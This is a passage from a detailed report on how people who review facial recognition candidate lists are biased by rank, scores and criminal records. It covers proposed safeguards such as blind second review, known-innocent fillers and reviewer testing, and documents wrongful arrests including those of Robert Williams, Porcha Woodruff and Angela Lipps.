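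The invented criminal record affected choices. Of the 84 people who chose someone in that task, about 43 chose the man with the record, 22 chose the prisoner and 19 chose the Coast Guard veteran. The effect on similarity ratings was weaker. Participants rated the man with the record as somewhat more similar to the robber than the veteran was, but the differences across all three backgrounds fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some people may have chosen him because they thought he was more likely to commit a robbery, even if they didn't think he looked much more like the robber.

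A past conviction can be a legitimate reason to investigate someone, but it isn't evidence of whether two photographs show the same person. If the conviction influences the reviewer's judgment, and the investigator then cites it as support for the match, the same fact counts twice. Stewart and Kukucka warn about this double counting. It could happen because some systems show arrest records beside the candidates.

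More than a quarter of the time, participants who made a choice picked a man who couldn't have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the timing, and took it as a sign of guilt. Participants may well have read carelessly, since 86% made at least two mistakes on a six-item memory check.

The experiment can't show whether a criminal record influences people more than a score does. The faces in the score task were all white and those in the background task were all Black, while most participants were white. People generally find it harder to compare faces of another race, which could have made participants rely more on the text in the background task.

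The experiment also can't show whether seeing a score makes people more willing to choose someone. In the score task, 74% of participants chose one of the three innocent men, compared with 57% in the background task. But students in an earlier trial of the photographs had rated the white candidates as more similar to their suspect than the Black candidates were to theirs. That difference alone could explain why more people chose someone in the score task. To isolate the effect of scores, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same faces without them.

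### When someone else has already given an answer

In most experiments on machine advice, participants see one pair of photographs at a time with the software's answer, "same" or "different", and then give their own. This is closer to checking a passport than to reviewing a candidate list, but police reviewers face a similar task when a colleague asks them to confirm a proposed match.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with twelve difficult pairs of faces and two easy pairs of celebrities. They excluded 33 people who got the celebrities wrong. Some of the rest saw no labels, while others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another person. Each labelled booklet had two versions, with every pair's label reversed in the second.

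| Label | Pairs of different people judged "same" | Pairs of the same person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A "same person" label made people more likely to answer "same", whether or not that was correct. One explanation is that the labels distracted people from the faces. Another is that people looked just as carefully but needed less resemblance to say "same". Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, to separate these possibilities. It calculates two numbers from the rates in the table:

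d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The true positive rate here is the share of same-person pairs that people judged "same", and the false positive rate is the share of different-person pairs they judged "same". The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. A lower c means they are more willing to answer "same".

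With the "same person" label, the rates of 72% and 25% convert to 0.58 and −0.67, giving a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of 0.05. With the "different people" label, the rates of 66% and 17% convert to 0.41 and −0.95, giving a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of 0.27. Only the difference in c exceeded the margin of error. The labels changed how much resemblance people required, without making them noticeably worse at seeing differences.

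A computer's label had almost the same effect as a person's, although 18% of participants who were asked about other people said they didn't trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% for computers. The problem therefore isn't limited to automation bias. A second reviewer who knows a colleague has accepted a candidate could be influenced in the same way, even if neither has seen the software's score.

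Telling people to ignore the software's advice may not stop it from influencing them. According to Kokje and colleagues, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that people were more accurate when the software was right, even if they had been told to disregard it. After a round in which the software made no mistakes and people received feedback on their answers, they relied on it more and made more errors when it was later wrong.

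### Why people can do worse than the software advising them

Carragher and Hancock measured how much people gain from advice that is usually correct. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the software's answer beside each pair. The researchers based these answers on a real algorithm but added errors, because the algorithm had judged all 168 pairs correctly. The table shows the average accuracy of the groups that received advice.

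| Advice | Software alone | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Highly accurate, with similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate, but people didn't know how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor, but people didn't know how accurate | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

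Good advice improved people's answers, but they still did much worse than the software alone. In the first row, the software was wrong about two of the 84 pairs, while people with its advice were wrong about 14 on average. So at least 12 of those 14 errors were on pairs the software had judged correctly. The participants often overruled the software even though they knew it was right 97.6% of the time.

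Participants also accepted some of the software's mistakes. Each of the two sets of photographs included one pair of different people whom the software wrongly labeled as the same person. Accuracy on these pairs fell by about 15 percentage points on average in the group that saw the software's advice, and by less than three points in the group that did not. Two pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but accepting a false match is the error most likely to harm an innocent person in a police search.

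Correct advice raised accuracy by about 14 points when both photographs showed the same person, and by about three when they showed different people. If the same were true of police reviewers, advice from software would help them find culprits more than it would help them reject strangers.

People seemed to notice when the software was unreliable, even if nobody told them, and poor advice had little effect on their accuracy. But they weren't good at spotting individual mistakes. In a final experiment, the software was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly without help, and participants still often failed to correct its errors.

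Similarity scores did not significantly affect performance in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues, scores improved accuracy slightly and made people more certain of their answers, but did not help them reject wrong advice. A reviewer could therefore become more confident without getting better at catching the software's mistakes.

Kokje and colleagues also tested 94 participants with advice from FaceNet, which was right about 93% of the pairs. People again did better with advice than without it, but on average they did not beat the software. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than their overall average without advice. The pairs that FaceNet got wrong may also be harder for people, which could explain some of that drop. Carragher and Hancock's comparison is fairer because their control group judged the same pairs without advice.

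When participants saw advice but no figure for its accuracy, 40 of the 94 scored higher than the FaceNet software. Attitudes to technology may also affect how much people benefit from advice. Kokje and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who tended to trust automation gained more from its advice. Trust helps when the advice is usually right, but a reviewer who trusts it completely can't catch its errors.

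In the experiments, the software could return "different", but a search without a threshold can't reject every candidate. These results therefore don't mean that police should remove the reviewer and rely on the software alone. Comparing the software's decisions with a reviewer's makes more sense when the search has a strict threshold.

### How much of this applies to police reviewers

Only some of these findings come from people who review faces for a living and work with lists.

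| Finding | What people compared | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers often choose a stranger or miss the right person | Lists of eight faces | Passport staff, examiners and untrained people |
| Specialist examiners choose fewer strangers | Lists of eight faces | Seven examiners, compared with other staff and untrained people |
| Longer lists lead to more errors | Lists of faces | Professional reviewers and novices |
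| People favor whatever is at the top | Lists of fingerprints | Fingerprint examiners |
| High scores make faces look more similar | Lists of three faces | Untrained people |
| A criminal record attracts wrong choices | Lists of three faces | Untrained people |
| An earlier answer changes how much resemblance people require | Pairs of faces | Untrained people |
| People overrule good advice and accept bad advice | Pairs of faces | Untrained people |

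The claim that police reviewers favor the first face because it is first rests on an inference from fingerprint searches. The inference is reasonable because the two kinds of search work in much the same way, but the size of the effect in facial recognition is unknown. The idea that better algorithms make review harder is also an inference. The evidence that reviewers make many errors on candidate lists is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on rank or scores.

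Training might protect reviewers from some of these influences. Professional facial examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, according to research cited by Stewart and Kukucka. But irrelevant information can still influence experts. In another study they cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a mock crime scene, misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as it did students.

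Many people who run face searches aren't trained examiners. A 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Experiments with untrained volunteers may be a better guide to searches like these than the results of seven specialists at a passport office.

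## Changes to the review that reduce reliance on rank and score

Police forces can reduce some of these influences by changing what reviewers see and in what order. The procedure below begins before the search and ends with a second reviewer. Much of it is based on research on fingerprints or eyewitnesses, so the table lists the type of evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
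| Reject unusable probes | Tests of face searches show the harm from poor images; the rule itself is untested | Lost leads |
| Set a threshold | Tested on face searches, without reviewers | Misses culprits with low scores |
| Limit the list length | Tested on face lists | Misses culprits who rank lower |
| Remove names and criminal history | Bias shown on face lists; removal untested | Changes to the software |
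| Hide scores and shuffle candidates | Borrowed from fingerprints | Reviewer loses real information |
| Warn that the person may be absent | Borrowed from eyewitness research | Reviewers may miss more culprits |
| Show faces one at a time | Borrowed from eyewitness research | Slower review |
| Record a judgement before revealing machine data | Borrowed from other forensic comparisons | More record-keeping |
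| Add known-innocent fillers | Borrowed from eyewitness research | Longer lists |
| Get a blind second judgement | Influence of earlier answers shown on face pairs; blind review of lists untested | Staff time, more missed culprits |

### Before the reviewer sees any candidates

Someone should first check whether the probe shows enough of the face to compare. In OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), this check is the first of four stages, followed by comparison, evaluation and verification by another person. (OSAC is an American organization, hosted by NIST, that develops standards for forensic science.)

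Software can sometimes find the right person from an image too poor for a reviewer to judge. If the reviewer can't make out the ears, nose or eyes, they can't check the software's answer and must rely mostly on rank and score. Rejecting the image prevents this, but it also means missing any culprit the software would have found. Detroit's police accepted that drawback in a 2023 policy that bars searches with low-quality images, according to *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

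The reviewer also needs the unedited probe. The Perpetual Line-Up's *Model Face Recognition Use Policy* lets examiners enhance an image for the search but requires them to compare candidates with the original. OSAC (2026) repeats this rule in a warning about generative AI tools, which can turn a poor image into a sharp, convincing one.

A score threshold removes some strangers from the candidate list before a reviewer can choose them. White, Towler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise*, report the conclusions of a workshop of researchers, police and government staff. They advise setting the threshold from scores on an organization's own images. They also suggest considering different thresholds for different demographic groups, because a single threshold can produce unequal error rates. In a police search, though, someone would have to guess the unknown person's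 group from the probe image, and would apply the wrong threshold if they guessed incorrectly.

A threshold can also make the next steps, shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores, less useful. In an example from a NIST presentation, a threshold of 3.0 cuts a list of eight candidates to one, who scored 3.142. The next candidate scored 2.998. With only one candidate left, shuffling does nothing, and the reviewer knows who ranked first even if the score is hidden.

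Limiting list length has more direct support, since Heyer and colleagues found that longer lists led to more errors. A force could run searches for people it has already identified and find the length beyond which extra candidates rarely include the right person. It might then show ten faces by default and require a written reason for showing more.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Linear sequential unmasking is a method for deciding what information an examiner receives and when. The examiner never gets information that is irrelevant to the comparison. They get relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible, and document its effect on their judgement. Forensic scientists proposed an earlier version in 2008 for interpreting DNA samples. Stewart and Kukucka recommend an expanded version, which Kukucka helped develop, for face searches.

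A reviewer using this method would note the visible features of the probe before looking at any candidates. They would then see the candidates' faces and the dates of the photographs, because the dates help explain changes caused by age. They wouldn't see names, criminal records or witness statements, which can't show whether two faces belong to the same person. Scores and ranks are relevant but could bias the reviewer, so the reviewer would see them only after recording a judgement, or not at all.

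The best evidence for removing criminal records is Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment, in which an invented record led participants to choose the wrong candidate. They also cite an experiment by Charman and colleagues (2009) that supports withholding witness statements. Mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-generated picture of the culprit and were told that two witnesses had identified one of the suspects. They thought that suspect looked most like the picture, although the researchers had picked the suspect at random.

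Removing this information does little harm to the investigation, because the investigator can look at it later and rule out, for example, a candidate who was in prison when the crime happened. With names hidden, the reviewer may not realize that two candidates are photographs of the same person, so the software should group them.

Shuffling the list and hiding the scores should stop a reviewer from favoring the first candidate just because it is first. Gibb and Riemen (2023) proposed both changes for fingerprint searches. The evidence for them is weaker for faces, because Stewart and Kukucka found that scores had no effect on people's choices, and the evidence on position comes from fingerprints.

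### Warnings and one face at a time

Stewart and Kukucka recommend warning reviewers of candidate lists that the culprit may be absent and showing them the photographs one at a time. Police can take both measures with witnesses at a lineup, who sometimes choose the person who looks most like the culprit even if the resemblance is poor. A reviewer given ten wrong faces can make the same mistake.

A useful warning would include how often the right person is missing from the candidate list. "Most lists do not contain the person" is more informative than "the person may not be listed", if the force has evidence that it is true. A warning could also make reviewers so cautious that they miss culprits, so a force should measure both false matches and missed matches before and after introducing it.

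Viewing faces one at a time may help reviewers less than it helps witnesses. A witness compares each photograph with a memory, while a reviewer can compare it directly with the probe and return to earlier candidates. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, participants rated each candidate beside the probe with no time limit, but all three candidates were on the same page. Most participants still chose an innocent man. Rating the candidates separately therefore didn't prevent the error, though the experiment didn't test showing each face alone.

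### Does hiding rank and score lose correct identifications?

Hiding rank and score from reviewers withholds useful information. In the earlier example with half of the people enrolled, the first candidate was right in 40% of searches and one of the other nine was right in 7.5%. If that 7.5% were spread evenly across the nine, the first candidate would be almost 50 times as likely to be right as any one of them. A reviewer who doesn't know the order might reject the first candidate over a small doubt or choose the wrong person from far down the list.

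Some experimental evidence supports this objection. Carragher and Hancock's participants judged pairs of faces more accurately when they could see good advice from software. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment can't measure how many correct identifications reviewers would miss if scores were hidden, because the right person was never on the list.

But police can hide the ranking from the reviewer and still use it afterwards. Suppose that a reviewer who can't see the ranking accepts the right person 70% of the time and any given stranger 10% of the time. If the accepted candidate ranked first, the reviewer's acceptance raises the chance that he is the right person from 40% to 82%. If he ranked fifth, it raises the chance from 0.8% to about 6%. Police who check the ranking after the review would therefore know that the first candidate is a much stronger lead.

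Suppose the reviewer can see the ranking and becomes more willing to accept the first candidate, whether or not that candidate is the right person. The reviewer now accepts the first candidate 75% of the time when it is the right person and 25% of the time when it is a stranger.

| First candidates in 1,000 searches (invented) | Ranking hidden | Ranking visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right person accepted | 280 | 300 |
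| Stranger accepted | 60 | 150 |
| Accepted candidates who are right | 82% | 67% |

Reviewers who see the ranking identify 20 more culprits but also implicate 90 more innocent people. The real effect could be much smaller, or the ranking could help reviewers tell the right person from a stranger. To find out, researchers would need to give reviewers the same lists with and without the ranking, including some lists that contain the right person.

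### Permanent hiding or later disclosure

Stewart and Kukucka consider permanently hiding the scores the most cautious approach, because it gives the most confidence that the reviewer judged only the faces. The alternative is to reveal the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision and require the reviewer to document any later change to it. This doesn't prevent bias, but it lets anyone who reads the file see how much the scores influenced the result.

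For most forces, it seems better to record the reviewer's judgement before revealing rank and score, because this preserves an independent judgement and keeps the software's information available. It works only if the original judgement stays in the file and the investigator sees it. If a reviewer rejects every face, then accepts one after learning that it had a very high score, the investigator should treat the result as a lead from the software that the reviewer initially rejected. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2022) covers notes, marked-up images and electronic records, so forces already have a model for such a file.

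Permanently hiding the scores from the reviewer makes more sense if someone else can combine them with the reviewer's ratings. White and colleagues describe a system that shows a short list in random order, asks the reviewer to rate each face in turn, and combines those ratings with the software's scores. They note that nobody had tested this in operational work. A force would have to put the ratings and scores on a common scale before averaging them, because developers' scales differ so much.

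### Adding people who are known to be innocent

If a witness picks a filler from a lineup, the police know the witness made a mistake. A normal candidate list has no fillers, so a wrong choice looks the same as a right one. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces to the list of people who can't have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened.

Suppose a list contains five candidates and five fillers, the right person is absent, and all ten faces resemble the probe equally. Half of the reviewer's wrong choices should then be fillers. If a reviewer chooses fillers on 20 of 100 such lists, the reviewer probably chose an innocent candidate on about 20 others. The force can therefore estimate its error rate from ordinary work, even if it never solves the cases.

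Fillers could also help when a strict threshold leaves only one candidate. If that candidate appears among five similar fillers, the reviewer doesn't know which one the software selected and has to pick him out by face alone.

The fillers must look as much like the probe as the real candidates do. Software picks the candidates from perhaps millions of photographs, but a collection of dead people's photographs would be much smaller and contain fewer close lookalikes. Reviewers might also recognize fillers by the age of the pictures. If the fillers are easy to reject, the force will underestimate how often its reviewers choose innocent candidates. Fillers also either make the list longer or take the places of real candidates, one of whom might be the culprit.

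### A second reviewer who doesn't know the answer

A second reviewer can catch mistakes, but Howard and colleagues found that knowing someone else's answer makes people more likely to agree with it. The second reviewer therefore shouldn't know whom the first one chose, or whether they chose anyone.

The second reviewer should receive the whole candidate list in a new random order, without the first reviewer's name or notes. If they receive only the probe and one candidate, they can guess that a colleague has already accepted that face, even with the name and notes hidden. If reviewing the whole list would take too long, the force could send the chosen candidate mixed with several rejected ones.

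IDEMIA (2025) recommends a stricter procedure, in which two more experts review the result blind and the investigator receives a positive result only if all three agree. The table shows how such rules could affect results, assuming that each reviewer accepts the right person 70% of the time and a particular stranger 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Reviewers who must agree (invented rates) | Right person accepted | Stranger accepted |
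|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 20% |
| Two | 49% | 4% |
| Three | 34% | 0.8% |

Requiring three people to agree almost eliminates false matches and also misses about two-thirds of the culprits on the lists. But the reviewers look at the same faces, and a close lookalike may mislead all three, so their errors are not independent. The third reviewer would therefore prevent fewer false matches than the table suggests.

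A force could reduce the number of missed culprits by averaging the reviewers' ratings instead of requiring unanimity. The Danish National ID Centre already uses a scale that could support this. Its double-blind comparisons end in a conclusion from −3 to +3, with 0 meaning inconclusive, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. If one reviewer gives a face +3 and another −2, the force should also tell the investigator about the disagreement, since the average of +0.5 hides it.

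### Training and practice

There is little evidence that ordinary training courses make people better at comparing unfamiliar faces. White and colleagues conclude that people score hardly any better on tests after professional courses than before. They also describe a review of 12 papers, covering 29 comparisons between professionals and novices, which found that most groups of staff who review faces did no better than the general population, though forensic examiners did. Some of the examiners' much longer training and practice may help, but researchers haven't established how much.

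Some of the training given to reviewers may be useless. OSAC's guide tells reviewers to compare individual features rather than rely on labels such as "round face", because different people apply them differently. In December 2023, OSAC (2023) listed the validity of facial comparison training as a research need.

Practice could matter more than courses. Fitzgerald summarizes a study by Heyer and colleagues that compared 150 novices with 99 professional reviewers. The novices had an error rate of 19%.

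| Faces or lists reviewed per day by professionals | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 24% |
| 11–50 | 18% |
| 51 or more | 10% |

The busiest reviewers made about half as many errors as novices, while the least busy made more. But this doesn't prove that practice caused the difference, because people who are naturally good at the work may stay in it longer or receive more of it. Daily practice also didn't seem to help the passport staff in the 2015 experiment.

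### Choosing people with exceptional ability

Super-recognizers are people who are exceptionally good at identifying faces without special training. In The Conversation's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, the psychologist David White describes a 2018 test in which super-recognizers, students and professionals decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Students made errors on more than 30% of the pairs, while the professional groups averaged less than 10%. Three of the 12 super-recognizers and nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score.

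Selecting reviewers for their ability to compare faces is promising because that ability is stable. White and colleagues write that it is largely genetic and that tests measure it about as reliably as IQ tests measure IQ. It is also separate from IQ, so a generally able detective may be poor at comparing faces. A large police force probably already employs some super-recognizers in other jobs and could find them by testing its staff.

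Job titles are a poor substitute for individual tests. In the 2018 test, people's scores in every group ranged from random guessing to perfect accuracy. Super-recognizers can also be worse with faces of another ethnicity, so a force should test them with faces like those in its searches. It should test them more than once, with different photographs each time, because someone can do well by luck. In 2020, White and colleagues knew of only three standard tests suitable for experts.

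### Combining independent judgements

Averaging several people's answers can reduce errors they don't share. In the 2018 test, groups of people reached near-perfect accuracy this way. Combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy, which neither had achieved alone.

These results support asking people to judge the faces before they see the software's scores, because combining human and software judgements works best when they are independent. But the participants judged pairs of photographs, and the software hadn't selected the strangers from a gallery of millions. In a police search, every stranger on the candidate list is there because the software gave them a high score, so its scores may be much less useful for correcting the reviewer's mistakes.

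### Testing reviewers with lists that lack the right person

A force can build realistic tests from cases in which other evidence has established who is in the probe. It removes every photograph of that person from a copy of the gallery, including any filed under another name, and runs the search. The software then returns a list of real lookalikes, and the correct answer is "none of them". The force should also include lists that contain the right person, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. A few unusable probes would test whether reviewers reject those too.

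The share of test lists that include the right person should be close to the share in real searches, since people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Reviewers should also have their usual screens and amount of time. The force can then count separately how often they choose the wrong person and how often they miss the right one.

A small test can make reviewers look safer than they are. Suppose a reviewer makes no false identifications on 60 independent lists that lack the right person. The upper 95% bound on the true error rate, p, comes from

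(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%.

A reviewer with an error rate of 4% would get through 60 such lists without a mistake about 9% of the time, so the test can't confidently rule out that rate. If a force ran 1,000 searches and the right person was missing from 800 of the lists, a 4% error rate would produce 32 false identifications. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 lists without an error.

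The lists also need to be independent. If twelve reviewers judge the same five lists, there are 60 answers but only five sets of faces, and all five may be unusually easy. Pooling the answers can also hide a bad reviewer. Someone who wrongly chooses a stranger from 40% of lists has about an 8% chance of making no mistakes on five.

Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are taking a test. White and colleagues therefore suggest secretly mixing test cases with ordinary work, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners. A police force would need to intercept the answers to test cases before they reached an investigator, or the test could lead the investigator to question an innocent person.

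### What professional guidance recommends

Professional guidance covers some of this procedure but says less about rank and score. OSAC's guide tells reviewers to check image quality and compare features, but it explicitly excludes facial recognition algorithms, so it doesn't cover the order of a candidate list. It says that a second person "may" verify a review done for an investigative lead and "should" verify an examination for court. The second person can review the first opinion or do an independent analysis, so the check need not be blind.

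The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) has more than 50 members, including police and intelligence agencies and companies that sell the software. In 2023, it asked for comments on a guide to investigative leads, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. Fitzgerald describes a FISWG draft on the same subject that was open for comment until May 2026. The draft requires a disclaimer that the result is not a positive identification and instructs police to find other evidence. Hiding scores and shuffling lists would affect which candidate investigators choose as a lead, whereas the draft's rules affect what they do after that choice.

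In his advice for examining individual cases, Fitzgerald asks whether a second reviewer verified the comparison and whether the reviewers knew each other's decisions. The US Department of Justice advises reviewers to look at several top candidates. This should make them less likely to accept the first face automatically, but they can follow the advice and still see every rank and score.

Standards for reviewers are also incomplete. NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* lists a standard for training reviewers to competency as under development in 2026. The International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic specialists, says that skilled practitioners should spend at least half their working time on facial identification. It offers no certification in the field, according to its *Discipline Overview*, so a police force can't use an IAI certificate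 to show that a reviewer is competent.

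## Arrests and stops in which a search result was taken as an identification

Records of wrongful arrests rarely give the arrested person's rank on the candidate list. In the best-documented case, the examiner chose the ninth face. Most of the other records show only that police trusted a reported match.

### Robert Williams

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills from the store's security video to the Michigan State Police. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner there, chose one and cropped other people out of it. She later described the facial recognition search under oath, in a lawsuit that Robert Williams brought with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

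According to the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson received two lists of 243 faces, one from NEC's algorithm and one from Rank One's (the company now called ROC). Both had searched the same state database of driver's licence photographs and mugshots. A search of an FBI database returned nothing, and she didn't know why. Williams was ninth on Rank One's list and didn't appear on NEC's. Coulson answered "Nothing" when the lawyer asked what she had done with the information that he was missing from NEC's list.

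That disagreement was a reason to doubt the identification. If one algorithm ranks a man ninth and another leaves him out of its first 243 candidates, his rank may result from how the first algorithm measures similarity. The disagreement didn't prove that he was the wrong man, because an algorithm can also miss the right person when the image is poor.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on Williams's behalf, says that the matching picture came from an expired licence and that his newer licence photograph didn't come up as a likely match. This was a second warning, because experiments by Bhatta and colleagues showed that a stranger's other photographs tend to rank much lower than the one that happened to resemble the probe. Coulson hadn't checked whether the licence was current, and no rule required her to compare the probe with Williams's other pictures.

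Coulson could see the order of the faces and the score below each one, though she testified that she doesn't look at the scores. She usually compares about the first 25 faces when the probe is clear and about the first 150 when it isn't. She couldn't recall how many she compared this time, or whether she continued past Williams. She remembered liking the tips of his ears, the shape of his nostrils, his lips and his cheeks. But according to the complaint, a cap and its shadow hid much of the face in the probe image, and Detroit's police chief later called the image blurry.

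So she didn't accept the first candidate, but the order may still have influenced her, since someone reading from the top would reach the ninth face early.

A second examiner agreed with Coulson, but had received only the report naming Williams, without the candidate lists or Coulson's notes. The Detroit police received the same report. It carried a warning in capital letters that it wasn't a positive identification or probable cause to arrest, and it didn't include the scores or the other candidates.

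Detective Donald Bussa then put Williams's current licence photograph in a photo lineup. According to the ACLU complaint, he tried and failed to show the lineup to people who had been in the store, where at least one salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face. He instead showed it to a security consultant who had only watched the video. A detective had already told her about the facial recognition match, and she picked Williams after comparing the photographs with a still she had brought.

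Bussa wrote in the warrant request that facial recognition had produced a "hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams, but he didn't mention that the consultant wasn't an eyewitness. Both identifications were comparisons with the same poor video, although they looked like separate pieces of evidence.

Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and jailed him for about 30 hours. The complaint says that he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and that police never looked into where he had been. They also had a license plate number linked to the thief but not to Williams. The prosecutor dropped the case and apologized, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Detroit later paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules.

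### Porcha Woodruff

In 2023, Detroit police ran a facial recognition search on gas station video from a carjacking, and the software returned an old booking photograph of Porcha Woodruff. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, report that police did not use this photograph in the lineup. They used one from an old driver's licence, although a newer licence photograph existed. The victim picked Woodruff. Press accounts show that police trusted the match, but they don't give her rank or score, so she may not have been the first candidate.

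Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim's description of the culprit hadn't mentioned a pregnancy. She spent 10 hours in jail according to the Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025), or 11 according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. She left that night on a $100,000 personal bond, and a judge dismissed the charges less than a month later for insufficient evidence, according to Popular Science's *Pregnant woman arrested after facial recognition tech error*.

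Woodruff's lawsuit failed in August 2025. The judge called her arrest and jailing "troubling for many reasons" but found that her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer who prepared the warrant lacked probable cause, according to The Gander's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). The officer wasn't immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he planned to appeal. Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides didn't reach an agreement, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

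The court based its ruling on what the officer knew when she asked for the warrant, so the ruling isn't evidence that the match was right. This case would not appear in a count of successful lawsuits.

### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later, detective Matthew Shute ran a facial recognition search on a still from a blurry video in which a hood and a surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face. The system compared the still with more than 250,000 mugshots and returned several people, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin. The Post doesn't give Gatlin's rank or score, or say why Shute chose him over the others.

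According to the software's manual, images needed to be high quality. Gatlin's lawyer, Brooke Lima, described the system as "a search engine that is determined to give you a result", and pointed out that it searched only photos of people who had been arrested. Gatlin was in the gallery because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

The victim had a brain injury and told police he remembered very little. Police showed him six photographs, and he first pointed to a man other than Gatlin. A detective asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and clothing, then to picture the two remaining men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. His choice was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin had no apparent connection to the station, owned a truck and rarely took public transport. But he couldn't prove where he had been during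 the attack, because police first approached him eight months later.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release and had to go back. In February 2024 a judge watched body-camera video of the lineup and ruled that the identification couldn't be used. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and he sued in January 2025.

### Angela Lipps

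A woman used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo ran a face search that returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. Accounts differ on which image the police searched with. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* describes surveillance video, but Wendela, in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, says the match came from the picture on the fake ID. SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale* reports that Fargo's then police chief said the same, which makes the ID picture more likely.

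A thief can put somebody else's photograph on a fake ID, so even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card. To connect that person to the thefts, police also had to compare her with the woman in the bank video.

Fargo detective Lucas Heck looked at Lipps's driver's licence and social media pictures and sought a nationwide arrest warrant. She alleges in her lawsuit that her build, face and tattoos didn't match those of the woman on video, and that no bank witness had identified her. Her bank records later showed that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the thefts. None of these accounts includes a rank or score, so again we know only that police trusted a reported match.

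She was detained for about five and a half months, though reports variously say four, five or six. Marshals arrested her in July 2025, she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, officers flew her to North Dakota in late October, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. The four-month figure seems to cover only Tennessee. SocialMag says the jail there held her over alleged probation violations in old, unrelated cases, while other accounts say she was awaiting extradition. Gatlin's detention was much longer, although one of her lawyers believes hers is the longest wrongful detention involving AI in US history.

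Prosecutors dismissed the case but can refile it if they find more evidence. In September 2026 Lipps sued Heck and the city for $10 million. In their answer, the defendants deny violating her rights and say that other agencies ran the searches and that investigators also used other methods, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They admit that Fargo police had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it.

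### Jalil Richardson and Robert Dillon

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida ran the searches in both of these cases. In April 2025, a man bought a car in a Jacksonville parking lot and then learned it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. That figure is a similarity score, not the chance that he was the seller. Reason doesn't report where he ranked among the candidates.

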